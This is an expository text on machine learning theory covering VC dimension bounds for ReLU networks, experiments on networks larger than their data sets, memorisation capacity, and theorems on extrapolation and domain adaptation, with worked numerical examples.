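For ReLU networks with W parameters (weights and biases) in L layers, Bartlett and colleagues proved that the VC dimension is at most of order WL log W. They also constructed networks whose VC dimension is at least of order WL log(W/L), though this lower bound does not hold for every architecture of the same size. Unless L is nearly as large as W, the two bounds have the same order, so the maximum VC dimension for a given number of parameters grows roughly in proportion to depth. For units that output only 0 or 1, the maximum is of order W log W at any depth.

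The upper bound comes from fixing m inputs and varying the weights. The sum entering a first-layer unit is linear in the weights, and its sign decides whether the unit is on or off. These signs, for all units and all m inputs, divide the weight space into regions. Within one region, each first-layer unit is either off or passes its sum on unchanged for a given input, so the sums entering the second layer are polynomials of degree two in the weights. Their signs divide each region further, and so on up to the output.

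A lemma based on work by Warren limits the number of pieces at each stage. Under this lemma, m polynomials of degree at most d in w variables, with w no larger than m, have at most 2(2emd/w)^w sign patterns. Multiplying these limits over the layers bounds the growth function. The polynomials at each layer involve all the weights up to that layer, so the weights near the input enter the product repeatedly. This repetition produces the factor L and suggests that weights near the input add more to the VC dimension than weights near the output.

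The lower bound uses bit extraction, as Yarotsky's deep approximations do. Each input encodes a pair (i, j). The first layer selects the i-th of about W stored numbers, and the later layers extract its j-th binary digit, which is the label. The network can extract on the order of L log(W/L) digits, and the stored numbers can be chosen to give the pairs any combination of labels. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that no ReLU network of this size can extract more digits than that order, so bit extraction cannot yield a better lower bound.

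### A dynamics network and its data set

Their upper bound has explicit constants, so one can evaluate it for a real architecture. For example, a network with 23 inputs, four hidden layers of 200 units and one output could predict one coordinate of a simulated robot's next state from 17 numbers describing the current state and 6 describing the action. The table gives the number of weights entering each layer of this network and how many times each weight counts towards the bound.

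| Layer | Weights | Times counted | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First hidden | 4,800 | 5 | 24,000 |
| Second hidden | 40,200 | 4 | 160,800 |
| Third hidden | 40,200 | 3 | 120,600 |
| Fourth hidden | 40,200 | 2 | 80,400 |
| Output | 201 | 1 | 201 |
| Total | 125,601 | | 386,001 |

Let S be the total contribution, 386,001. Let R be the sum, over the layers, of the layer's position times its number of units, which is 200 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) + 5 × 1 = 2,005. For a ReLU network, the theorem then gives

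VC dimension ≤ L + S log₂(4eR log₂(2eR)).

The inner logarithm is 13.4 and the outer one is 18.16, so the bound is 5 + 386,001 × 18.16, or about 7.0 million.

Suppose the engineer has 100,000 transitions, each a record of a state, an action and the next state, and wants to predict whether the coordinate will exceed some threshold. That is fewer transitions than the network has weights, and the bound on the VC dimension, 7.0 million, is 70 times the number of transitions. If the VC dimension is at least the number of samples, the growth function is 2^n and the term √(2 ln Π(n)/n) equals 1.18. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound on the error rate is uninformative. With a VC dimension of 7.0 million, this term would fall below 1 at about 38 million samples and reach 0.1 at about 12 billion.

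The figure of 7.0 million is only an upper limit, and the VC dimension of this architecture could be much lower. We can also bound the gap without using the VC dimension, because a computer stores each weight with finite precision. At 32 bits per weight, there are at most 2^(32 × 125,601) different networks, so the bound for finite classes applies. It requires about 139 million samples for a gap of 0.1, which is far fewer than 12 billion but still over a thousand times the data set. For 100,000 samples, it limits the gap only to 3.7, which is also uninformative.

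Both calculations assume independent samples. Successive transitions from one run of a robot resemble each other, so 100,000 of them may contain less information than 100,000 independent ones.

Classical theory would recommend a smaller network. Up to logarithms and constants, Petersen and Zech's bound is the sum of an estimation term, √(W/n), and an approximation term, W^(−r). For targets with two derivatives and 23 inputs, r is about 2/23. With n = 100,000, the two terms balance at about 0.43 each when the network has about 18,000 weights, a seventh of the number in the example. This guarantee is also weak, because two derivatives of smoothness help little with 23 inputs.

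An uninformative bound means that the size of the network class and the number of samples are not enough to show that the trained network will predict well. The network may still predict well, as many networks larger than their data sets do.

### Targets that a class of finite VC dimension must miss

The VC dimension also explains Yarotsky's lower bounds on network size. Petersen and Zech give the argument for target functions on the d-dimensional unit cube whose derivatives up to order s stay below a fixed bound. They lay a grid of points with spacing ε^(1/s) over the cube and build functions by placing bumps with a height of order ε on any selection of these points. The bumps are wide enough for their height that every function built this way is in the target class.

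Suppose the networks can approximate all these functions to within less than half the height of a bump. Then a network's output at a grid point exceeds half the bump's height exactly when the function it approximates has a bump there. Since bumps can be placed at any subset of the grid points, the networks shatter the whole grid, so their VC dimension is at least of order ε^(−d/s).

The VC dimension is at most of order WL log W, so WL must be at least of order ε^(−d/s), up to logarithmic factors. This agrees with Yarotsky's rates.

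This argument fails for average errors, because a network could be badly wrong at every grid point and still have a small average error. Achour and colleagues therefore counted functions instead of points. If every target lies within ε of some network, then the class contains at least as many networks that are ε apart from one another as there are targets 3ε apart. A theorem by Mendelson limits the number of such networks in terms of the fat-shattering dimension. The fat-shattering dimension is at most the pseudodimension, so the bounds on the pseudodimension of ReLU networks can replace it in Mendelson's theorem.

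### Random labellings

The smooth targets above require a good fit in the worst case. Kůrková and Sanguineti (2025), in *Networks with Finite VC Dimension*, studied how well a class fits a typical target. They fix a finite set of m inputs and draw the target at random from its possible labellings. Writing the labels as −1 and 1, they measure the error of a classifier h on a target f by the squared distance

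η = (1/m) Σ (f(x) − h(x))².

Each input on which f and h disagree adds 4 to the sum and every other input adds 0, so η is four times the share of inputs on which they disagree.

If all labellings are equally likely, any given classifier disagrees with the target on half of the inputs on average, so the mean of η is 2. Changing one label changes η by at most 4/m. A function of many independent variables that depends so little on each of them is nearly always close to its mean. By McDiarmid's inequality, which makes this precise, the probability that η is below 2 − λ is at most exp(−mλ²/8). Adding this up over all the labellings that the class can produce, the probability that any of its classifiers comes closer than 2 − λ is at most

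Π(m) exp(−mλ²/8).

The growth function is a polynomial in m when the VC dimension is finite, so for large m the exponential outweighs it.

For ReLU networks, Kůrková and Sanguineti derive Π(m) ≤ (4eLm)^(LW) from the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues. With a million inputs, five layers, 200 weights and λ = 0.4, (4eLm)^(LW) is about e^17,811 and exp(−mλ²/8) is e^(−20,000), so the probability is at most e^(−2,189). For almost every labelling, η is therefore at least 1.6 for every network in the class, so each network disagrees with the labelling on at least 40% of the inputs, compared with 50% for guessing. No training method can do better on these labellings with this class, because the theorem covers every setting of the weights.

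The same growth function makes it easy to bound the networks' true error. With a million independent samples from any one distribution, √(2 ln Π(n)/n) is 0.19, so the true error of any of these networks is at most about 19 percentage points above its training error. But if the labels are random, the bound only shows that all the networks predict poorly. A class with a larger growth function could fit more labellings closely but would need more samples for the same guarantee.

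### Why structured tasks escape

The result is quite different when some labellings are much more likely than others. Suppose each of the million inputs independently receives its usual label with probability 0.95, and one network in the class computes all the usual labels. This network disagrees with a random target on 5% of the inputs on average. By the same inequality, the chance that it disagrees on more than 6% is at most e^(−200). A single network therefore approximates almost every target the task is likely to produce. Kůrková and Sanguineti conclude that accuracy depends on whether the class contains functions that match the distribution of tasks.

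This is a narrow form of structure, because the labels at different inputs must still be independent. In most physical tasks, nearby inputs tend to have the same label. For example, the direction of the force on a pendulum changes only once as the angle goes from −π to π. If we record it at a million angles in order, only two million of the 2^1,000,000 possible labellings have at most one change, and a single threshold can produce any of them. Kůrková and Sanguineti leave correlated data to future work, so their theorem does not cover this case, but the count shows that a very small class can suit a task even though it can produce almost none of the possible labellings.

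Kůrková and Sanguineti's theorem does not contradict the universal approximation theorem, because it fixes the network's size and draws the target from all the labellings of a large set, whereas the universal approximation theorem fixes the target and lets the network grow until it is accurate. Any labelling of a million distinct inputs can be extended to a continuous function, so a large enough network can reproduce it. The bound on the growth function implies that a five-layer ReLU network needs at least about 7,800 weights to be able to produce all 2^1,000,000 labellings, though that many may not be enough.

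Adding weights or layers raises both the limit on how many labellings the network can produce and the number of samples that the uniform convergence bound requires. Kůrková and Sanguineti remark in their discussion that, for a fixed number of weights W, the VC dimension of ReLU networks increases exponentially with the number of layers L. This conflicts with the upper bound of order WL log W, which is proportional to L when W is fixed, and with their own bound on the growth function, where L multiplies W in the exponent.

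## Experiments with networks larger than their data sets

Kůrková and Sanguineti's theorem concerns networks too small to fit most labellings of their inputs. Many image classifiers, however, are large enough to fit almost any labelling of their training images. The VC bound is uninformative for these networks, and one might expect them to predict poorly. Most experiments on this question used test data from the same source as the training data, so they measured in-distribution error.

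### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard networks on correct labels, then trained the same architectures on random ones. They mainly used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all small colour photographs in ten classes. Two of the networks, Inception and AlexNet, are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position in the image. The other two are fully connected. The table gives results without regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting).

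| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

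All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. With the same training settings and only slightly longer training, they fitted the random labels almost as well, but did no better than guessing on the test images. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels. With true labels and no regularisation, its test accuracy was 59.8%.

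A VC bound depends on the network class, the number of samples and the confidence level, and it has to hold for every distribution, including one with random labels. Under that distribution, Inception's training error is 0 and its true error is 90%, so any bound of this kind must allow a gap of at least 90 percentage points. The bound is the same for the true labels, where the measured gap was only 14 points. (VC bounds strictly apply to two classes, for which random labels give a gap of 50 points, but the argument is the same.)

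Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d weights can give any outputs at n distinct inputs in d dimensions. The construction projects the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, and gives each input a hidden unit that switches on just before it. Each unit in turn can then correct the output at its own input without changing the outputs at earlier inputs.

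High capacity is therefore compatible with good in-distribution accuracy. Inception reached 85.75% without explicit regularisation, and adding random cropping and weight decay raised this only to 89.05%, so explicit regularisation does not account for most of the accuracy. The larger fully connected network had slightly more weights than Inception and also fitted its training set perfectly, but its test accuracy was 33 points lower, so the number of weights does not explain the differences between the networks. The convolutional architecture evidently has an inductive bias that suits photographs.

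### Double descent

The classical trade-off between approximation error and estimation error implies that test error first falls and then rises as a model grows. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) measured test error for models beyond the size at which they fit their training data exactly. They trained a network with one hidden layer on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. The hidden weights were random and fixed, and only the output weights were fitted, by least squares. When many settings of the output weights fit the data exactly, they chose the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights).

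The test error fell, then climbed to a sharp peak at 10,000 hidden units, where the number of units equals the number of images. At that size, the model was useless as a classifier. With more units, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. Networks with all their weights trained on 4,000 digits gave a similar curve. Their error peaked near 40,000 weights, one for each of the ten outputs on each image, which corresponds to only about 50 hidden units.

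Linear regression has the same peak, and there one can calculate it. Suppose there are n samples and p features with independent, normally distributed values, and the labels contain noise of variance 1. With the smallest-norm fit, the noise adds p/(n − p − 1) to the expected squared error when p is below n − 1, and n/(p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1. For 100 samples:

| Features | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
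| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error due to noise | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

When the number of features p is near the number of samples n, only one set of weights fits the data, and those weights are usually very large. With many more features, the smallest-norm fit spreads the noise thinly over all of them. These figures exclude the error from the part of the signal that 100 samples cannot determine.

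The peak also moves with the amount of data. With 200 features, increasing the number of samples from 100 to 190 raises the error due to noise from 1.0 to 21. Nakkiran and colleagues observed this effect in deep networks, where a larger training set can temporarily make a network of fixed size worse. Regularisation, including early stopping, reduces or hides the peak.

Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to the preference for small norms. When they fitted ten points on a line with random ReLU units, the scaled norm was 695 with 40 units and 159 with 4,000, and the larger model gave the smoother curve. They also proved a bound for noise-free labels and inputs drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional cube. It applies to targets with a finite norm in the function space that their model approaches as the number of units grows. Anywhere in the cube, the error of an exact fit is at most

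A exp(−B (n/log n)^(1/d)) × (norm of the target + norm of the fit),

where A and B are constants. Among exact fits, the one with the smallest norm has the smallest bound. The bound covers the gaps between samples, but not inputs outside the cube.

A control experiment in *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning* (2022) supports this explanation. It used 3,000 MNIST images and random ReLU units, and biased the fit towards a random point in weight space instead of towards zero. The further that point was from zero, the worse the large models performed, and the closer the curve came to the classical one. So extra units lower the error only if the fitting method also favours suitable functions among those that fit the data.

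Networks with all their weights trained may use extra units differently. In his thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) found that the units in the last hidden layer of very wide image classifiers form groups that carry the same information plus independent noise. A large enough random subset of the units could fit the training set alone. Beyond that size, the test error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of units, as it would if the extra units averaged out the noise. This happened only in regularised networks with zero training error.

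### A case in which uniform convergence fails

One response to the random-label experiments is to apply uniform convergence only to the functions that training finds on real data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed cases in which even this gives a bound so loose that it guarantees almost nothing.

In the simplest case, each input has a few signal coordinates, which point one way for the label 1 and the opposite way for −1, and D noise coordinates unrelated to the label. The noise coordinates are normally distributed with variance 32/D, so their squares sum to about 32. One step of gradient descent from zero produces a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of the m training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The classifier is correct when its output multiplied by the correct label is positive.

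On a new input, the signal contributes 4 to this result, and the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation √(1024m/D). With m = 1,000 samples and D = 1,000,000 noise coordinates, this standard deviation is about 1, so the classifier is wrong on about 0.004% of new inputs. On a training input, the noise contributes an additional 32, because that input's noise is part of the weights. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input, the 32 becomes −32, so the result is about −28 and the classifier gets all the altered inputs wrong.

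The altered data set is exactly as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric about zero. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small share of possible data sets, but the excluded ones must be the same for every classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that, whichever data sets are excluded, at least one remains along with its altered version. The bound on the gap must therefore be nearly 100 points, even though every classifier under consideration has a true error close to zero.

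Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The inputs had 1,000 dimensions, and the two classes lay on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1. As the number of training points, m, grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly as 1/√m. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all the moved points because its boundary bent around each training point. The moved points lie inside the support of the training distribution, so a network can have a low true error and still be wrong at many specific points that a random test set would almost never include.

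Several published generalisation bounds that use the size of the weights instead of their number can get worse with more data. When Nagarajan and Kolter trained a five-layer network on MNIST one image at a time, doubling the training set cut the test error by about 26% but raised two such bounds by about 60%. The bounds did better with larger training batches. Nagarajan and Kolter note that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

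### Bounds that depend on the learned function

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a much older kind of bound already explains these results. Before seeing the data, one gives each function h in a countable class a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function then satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

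The proof is the same as for finite classes, except that it divides the permitted failure probability among the functions in proportion to P(h). Functions with a large P(h) therefore get a tight bound, however many others the class contains. If P(h) is larger for functions with shorter descriptions, a function that takes C bits to describe has ln(1/P(h)) of at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

This bound distinguishes true labels from random ones. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits to describe, because random labels cannot be compressed. The added term is then 1.07, which makes the bound uninformative, as it should be for random labels. A network that fits the true labels and compresses to 1,000 bits would have an added term of 0.084.

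Real networks can come close to this. Wilson cites a result by Lotfi and colleagues (2022) that bounds the CIFAR-10 error of a model with millions of weights at 16.6%, with at least 95% probability. By the formula above, this bound requires a description of under 4,000 bits, or about 500 bytes. PAC-Bayes bounds, a related family, reduce the number of bits that count because they apply to a random draw from a set of good networks instead of a single one. The dynamics network, with 125,601 weights and 100,000 transitions, would have to be compressed to about 2,900 bits for a gap of 0.1.

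According to Wilson, researchers have extended these bounds to language models with billions of weights. They had to deal with a loss with no upper limit and successive words that are not independent. The latest work he cites, by Finzi and colleagues (2025), is consistent with the Chinchilla scaling laws, which relate a language model's loss to its size and the amount of training text. Some recent bounds become tighter as models grow, because larger models can take less memory to store once trained and compressed.

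Nagarajan and Kolter argued that PAC-Bayes bounds also become nearly vacuous in their examples, and that the informative ones often apply to a compressed or otherwise modified network. In their linear case, deleting the noise weights leaves a classifier with a good guarantee, but this guarantee cannot be transferred to the original classifier. Wilson replies that the bounds do apply to ordinary trained networks with fixed weights. Both points can hold because the bound covers any network with a short description, whereas the noise weights in the linear example record random training data and are hard to compress.

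Wilson argues more broadly that good generalisation requires only a flexible class of functions and a soft preference for simple ones. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that increases with the power of x. It fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that is not a neural network, reproduces Zhang and colleagues' results on partly randomised labels. Gradient descent may not be essential either. Wilson cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues (2022) that drew weights at random until a network fit the data and achieved competitive accuracy. He considers it an open question why the preference for simple functions is stronger in larger networks.

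### A defence of VC theory

Lee and Cherkassky (2022), in *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent*, reply that critics have used the wrong VC dimension. Training favours small weights, so in their view the relevant class contains only functions with small weights. For a linear classifier on N features whose inputs lie within a sphere of radius 1, the VC dimension h satisfies

h ≤ min(‖w‖², N) + 1,

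where ‖w‖ is the norm of the weights. With few features, N sets the limit. With many, the norm does, and it falls as the network grows.

They tested this on 800 images of the digits 5 and 8. A network with 2,000 random ReLU features had a squared norm of 3.3 and a test error of 3.7%. For a classifier with no training errors, they bounded the test error by (3h/n)(ln(n/h) + 1), which gives 8.0% when n is the 800 images and h is the squared norm of 3.3. A network of the same width with all its weights trained had a squared norm of 2.3, a test error of 3.1% and a bound of 5.9%. Across network sizes, the bound followed the shape of the measured test error curve.

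However, Lee and Cherkassky chose the constant 3 because it worked well on several data sets. With the constant 1, which they recommend for clean data, the first figure becomes 2.7%. This is less than the measured error, so with that constant the formula gives an estimate, not a guarantee. They also scaled each feature to between −1 and 1, which does not ensure that an input with 2,000 features lies within a sphere of radius 1.

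A solution with a larger norm can have a lower test error. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, preprocessing the MNIST images raised the norm of the solution from 220 to 390 but cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%. Still, Lee and Cherkassky agree with Wilson's main point that the number of weights is a poor measure of the capacity that matters for generalisation.

### How much a trained network can memorise

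VC dimension concerns what a network could do with some setting of its weights, but researchers can also measure how much information a network stores during training. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 symbols from a set of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits of information. The number of bits memorised is the information in the data set minus the number of bits needed to encode it using the trained model.

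As the data set grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million weights stored at most 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Models stored an average of 3.51 bits per weight at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit precision, so doubling the precision added little. These figures are lower limits on capacity, since models might store more with better training.

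The maximum VC dimension of a ReLU network grows with depth, but the capacity per weight that Morris and colleagues measured in transformers did not. At one width, it was 3.61 bits with one layer, 3.89 with two, 3.53 with four and 3.49 with eight. Although transformers are not plain ReLU networks, this suggests that ordinary training does not find the bit-extraction solutions behind the theoretical maximum. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per weight for small transformers trained on up to 9,300 random examples, so the figure of about 3.6 is not universal.

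Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text, which has patterns to learn. The models memorised small data sets. Test loss got worse as the information in the data approached the model's capacity, and improved rapidly once the information exceeded that capacity. One explanation they offer is that a model has to use what the samples have in common once it can no longer store each one separately.

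By this measure, large language models are usually smaller than their data sets. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model of this size trained on about 7 terabytes of text. That is nearly 2,000 times as much, although compressing the text would narrow the gap.

### VC estimates for a navigating robot

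In *Neural Network Memory Architectures for Autonomous Robot Navigation*, Chen, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared estimates of VC dimension with performance on a task unlike the training data. A simulated robot on a grid had to get past an obstacle that was either a dead end or a corridor between parallel walls, and it could not tell which until it reached the far end. Four networks learned to imitate a path planner. The first had no memory. The second was an LSTM, which carried an internal state from step to step. The third was a DNC, which also had a table it could read and write. The fourth was a DNC with a penalty on its memory weights.

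The training obstacles had even lengths from 2 to 20 metres. One test set used the odd lengths in between, and the other used lengths from 20 to 120 metres. Chen and colleagues estimated the VC dimension of each network's last layer from training data alone as R²‖w‖², where R is the radius of the smallest sphere enclosing the layer's inputs and w is the weight vector that separates one action from the others with the widest margin. The table gives the range of this estimate across the four possible actions. It lists success rates for corridors first, then for dead ends.

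| Network | VC estimate | Success, lengths in between | Success, longer obstacles | Correct actions, longer obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 5,740–8,559 | 84%, 52% | 75.5%, 47.5% | 65.1%, 58.9% |
| DNC | 386–1,221 | 100%, 100% | 56.5%, 54.5% | 65.9%, 69.7% |
| LSTM | 35–170 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 76.8%, 84.1% |
| DNC with penalty | 11–14 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 99.9% |

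The test on intermediate obstacle lengths could not distinguish between the three networks with memory, but the VC estimates ranked them in the same order as the test on longer obstacles. The match is less clear for the network without memory, which had by far the highest estimate, yet Chen and colleagues ranked it level with the plain DNC on the longer obstacles.

The estimates are better understood as scores than as VC dimensions, because many are far above 129, the maximum VC dimension of a linear classifier on the last layer's 128 inputs. The longer obstacles are also only partly new to the network. The robot's sensor reaches 5 metres, so its readings deep inside a long corridor resemble those in a short one, and the main difference is how long the network has to retain information about its current manoeuvre. VC theory gives no guarantee for obstacles longer than those in training, so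 the agreement in ranking is an empirical finding about four networks on one task.

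## Theorems on prediction where there are no training data

VC theory gives no guarantee outside the support of the training distribution, and no method can provide one from the training data alone. Suppose two functions f and g are equal on the support but differ at an input x outside it. A training set contains only inputs from the support and the target's values there, so any given training set is equally likely whether the target is f or g. A learning algorithm, even a randomised one, therefore makes the same predictions with the same probabilities in both cases.

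If f(x) and g(x) are 2M apart, any prediction at x is at least M away from one of them. If they are the labels 0 and 1, the algorithm is wrong at x with probability at least one half for one of the two targets. Neither bound depends on the number of samples, so collecting more does not help.

Many pairs of ReLU networks agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. For example, adding the term c·ReLU(θ − 0.5) to a network that fits the pendulum's force at angles up to 0.5 radians leaves the training error the same, because the extra unit outputs zero at every recorded angle. But c can change the slope beyond 0.5 radians by any amount. The gradient of the training error with respect to c is also zero, so gradient descent without weight decay leaves c at its initial value.

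In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) accordingly call extrapolation ill-posed in general and consider only targets with an explicit formula. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) prove a related result for systems that can settle into several long-run behaviours.

If the target function is restricted strongly enough, its values in the observed region determine its values elsewhere. For example, two functions given by convergent power series cannot be equal on an interval and differ elsewhere. However, two different functions of this kind can be so close on the interval that a noisy sample does not distinguish them.

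### No free lunch

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, published in 1996, also concerns inputs without training data. If every labelling of the inputs is equally likely, as in the earlier argument with coin-toss labels on a shattered set, a learner can only guess the labels it has not seen. Every algorithm therefore has the same error outside its training set when that error is averaged over all possible targets.

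Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* how Wolpert's theorem differs from the argument with two functions. The theorem assumes that the label of one input carries no information about the label of any other, which makes even interpolation impossible. Real targets are more regular. If a function changes slowly, each sample is informative about its neighbours, and the theorem no longer applies.

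Regularity does not defeat the argument with two functions, because both can be perfectly smooth. Aguilar and colleagues compare sin(x) with its Taylor polynomial of degree nine,

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362,880.

Between −π and π, the polynomial typically differs from the sine by about 0.2% of the sine's typical size. At 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. If the curve is the force on a pendulum, the polynomial fits every swing that stays below the top but is useless once the weight has gone over the top and round again.

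Samples from beyond π would soon rule out the polynomial, but under Wolpert's assumption they would give no information about the labels of other points. Allowing only periodic functions would also rule out the polynomial. Aguilar and colleagues accept this, but point out that the restriction supplies the information missing from the data.

### Noisy data and nearly equal functions

Aguilar and colleagues also give a version of the argument for functions that are only approximately equal on the training window. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between two candidates under the training distribution. The data are n samples of one candidate, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, and a rule must decide which candidate produced them. For any rule, at least one of the candidates is identified correctly with probability no greater than

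Φ(√n ε/(2σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

For ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, this limit is 0.60 with 100 samples, hardly better than a coin toss. It is 0.79 with 1,000 samples and 0.99 with 10,000.

The proof treats the n measured outputs as a point in n-dimensional space. Each of the two candidates predicts a position for this point, and noise shifts the point from that position with standard deviation σ in every direction. If the candidates are equally likely, the best rule is to choose the one whose predicted position is nearer to the measured point. This rule is correct with probability Φ(S/(2σ)), where S is the distance between the two predicted positions. The average of S² is nε², and random variation in the inputs can only lower the average success rate. The smaller of the two candidates' success rates cannot exceed their average, which gives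 the limit.

The limit applies to anything computed from samples in the window, including the training error and the error on a validation set from the same source. For the sine and the polynomial, ε is about 0.0016, so with σ = 0.2 a rule would need at least 170,000 samples to identify the correct function with 95% probability.

With enough samples, the limit approaches 1 and no longer constrains anything, which Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge is the case in several of their experiments. But a large network class contains far more than two candidates, including pairs that differ only through a unit that is inactive on the whole window, as in the pendulum example. For these pairs, ε is 0 and the limit is one half for any number of samples.

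### Samples just past the boundary

A few samples from just outside the window can help identify the right candidate as much as thousands from inside it. If n′ samples come from a strip beyond the boundary, and ε′ is the root-mean-square difference between the candidates at those samples, the best rule identifies the right candidate with probability Φ(√n′ ε′/(2σ)).

Suppose the difference is zero at the boundary and grows by 1 for each unit of distance from it. Over a strip of width w, the root-mean-square difference is w/√3, or 0.29 for a width of 0.5. With σ = 0.2, ten samples with this difference give a success probability of 0.99. If ε is 0.01 inside the window, reaching the same probability would take about 8,300 samples there.

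The advantage depends on how soon the candidates separate. Half a radian beyond π, the sine and the polynomial are only 0.034 apart, so ten samples from that strip would identify the right one with a probability of at most 61%. Two radians beyond π, they are 1.41 apart, and a single sample there would identify the right one with a probability of 99.98%. An engineer who does not know where the candidates separate cannot tell in advance how far out to sample. These samples also extend the support, so they do not help when data beyond the boundary are impossible to collect.

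### The bound for a changed distribution

A restriction on the class of classifiers can sometimes replace the missing samples. In their second theorem, Ben-David and colleagues bound a classifier's error under a new distribution using labelled data from the old one and unlabelled inputs from both. Let k be the VC dimension of the class and m the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

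new error ≤ old error + D/2 + 4√((2k ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m) + λ.

The old error is the true error under the training distribution, which one can bound from the training error by uniform convergence.

D estimates the distance between the two distributions from the unlabelled samples. As in their first theorem, this distance is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs, but it counts only disagreement sets, each made up of the inputs on which two classifiers in the class disagree. D can be computed by finding the disagreement set that best separates old inputs from new ones. If that set misassigns 10% of the old inputs and 10% of the new ones, then D/2 is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Finding the best set exactly is computationally intractable for most classes, so Ben-David and colleagues use approximations.

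The square-root term allows for error in estimating the distance from finite samples. It depends on VC dimension because the estimate must be accurate for all disagreement sets at once. Ben-David and colleagues bound the VC dimension of these sets by 2k. For lines in the plane, with k = 3 and δ = 0.05, the term is 32 percentage points with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution and 3.8 points with a million.

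The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors on the old and new distributions that any single classifier in the class achieves. Estimating it requires labels from the new distribution.

The proof compares the trained classifier h with the classifier h* that achieves λ. The new error of h is at most the new error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree on new inputs. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on old inputs by at most half the distance. Their rate of disagreement on old inputs is at most the sum of their old errors. The new error of h is therefore at most its old error plus half the distance plus λ, which is the sum of the old and new errors of h*.

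An example with 200 points on a line shows how much depends on λ. The old inputs are the even numbers from 0 to 198, and the new inputs are the odd numbers from 1 to 199. Inputs within each set are equally likely. Each classifier is a threshold that labels points 1 from some number upwards and 0 below it. The supports do not overlap, so the stricter distance in Ben-David and colleagues' first theorem takes its maximum value of 2. But two thresholds disagree only on an interval, and the numbers of old and new inputs in any interval differ by at most one, so half of the finer distance is only 0.01.

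Suppose even numbers are labelled 1 from 100 upwards and 0 below 100. If the odd numbers follow the same rule, λ is 0, and a classifier that labels every even number correctly is wrong on at most 1% of the odd ones. If the odd numbers follow the opposite rule, λ is 0.99, and the threshold at 100 is wrong on every odd number. The labelled even numbers and unlabelled odd numbers are the same in both cases, so the data do not show which case holds.

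### Assumptions that are not sufficient

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that might allow a learner to predict under a new distribution without labels from it. The first is that the unlabelled distributions are similar. The second is that some classifier in the class has low error under both, so that λ is small. The third is covariate shift, which means that the distribution of inputs changes but the rule for labelling them does not. They proved that if either of the first two assumptions fails, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under the other two.

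When the odd numbers have opposite labels, the covariate shift assumption holds because a single fixed rule labels all 200 points. The two distributions are also similar by the finer distance, but no threshold is accurate on both distributions.

To see why similarity is needed, suppose all the old inputs lie below 100 and have the label 0, while all the new inputs lie between 100 and 200. A threshold at 100 gives every new input the label 1, and a threshold at 200 gives them all the label 0. Neither threshold makes errors on the old inputs, so λ is 0 whichever one is the true rule, but the data cannot show which one it is.

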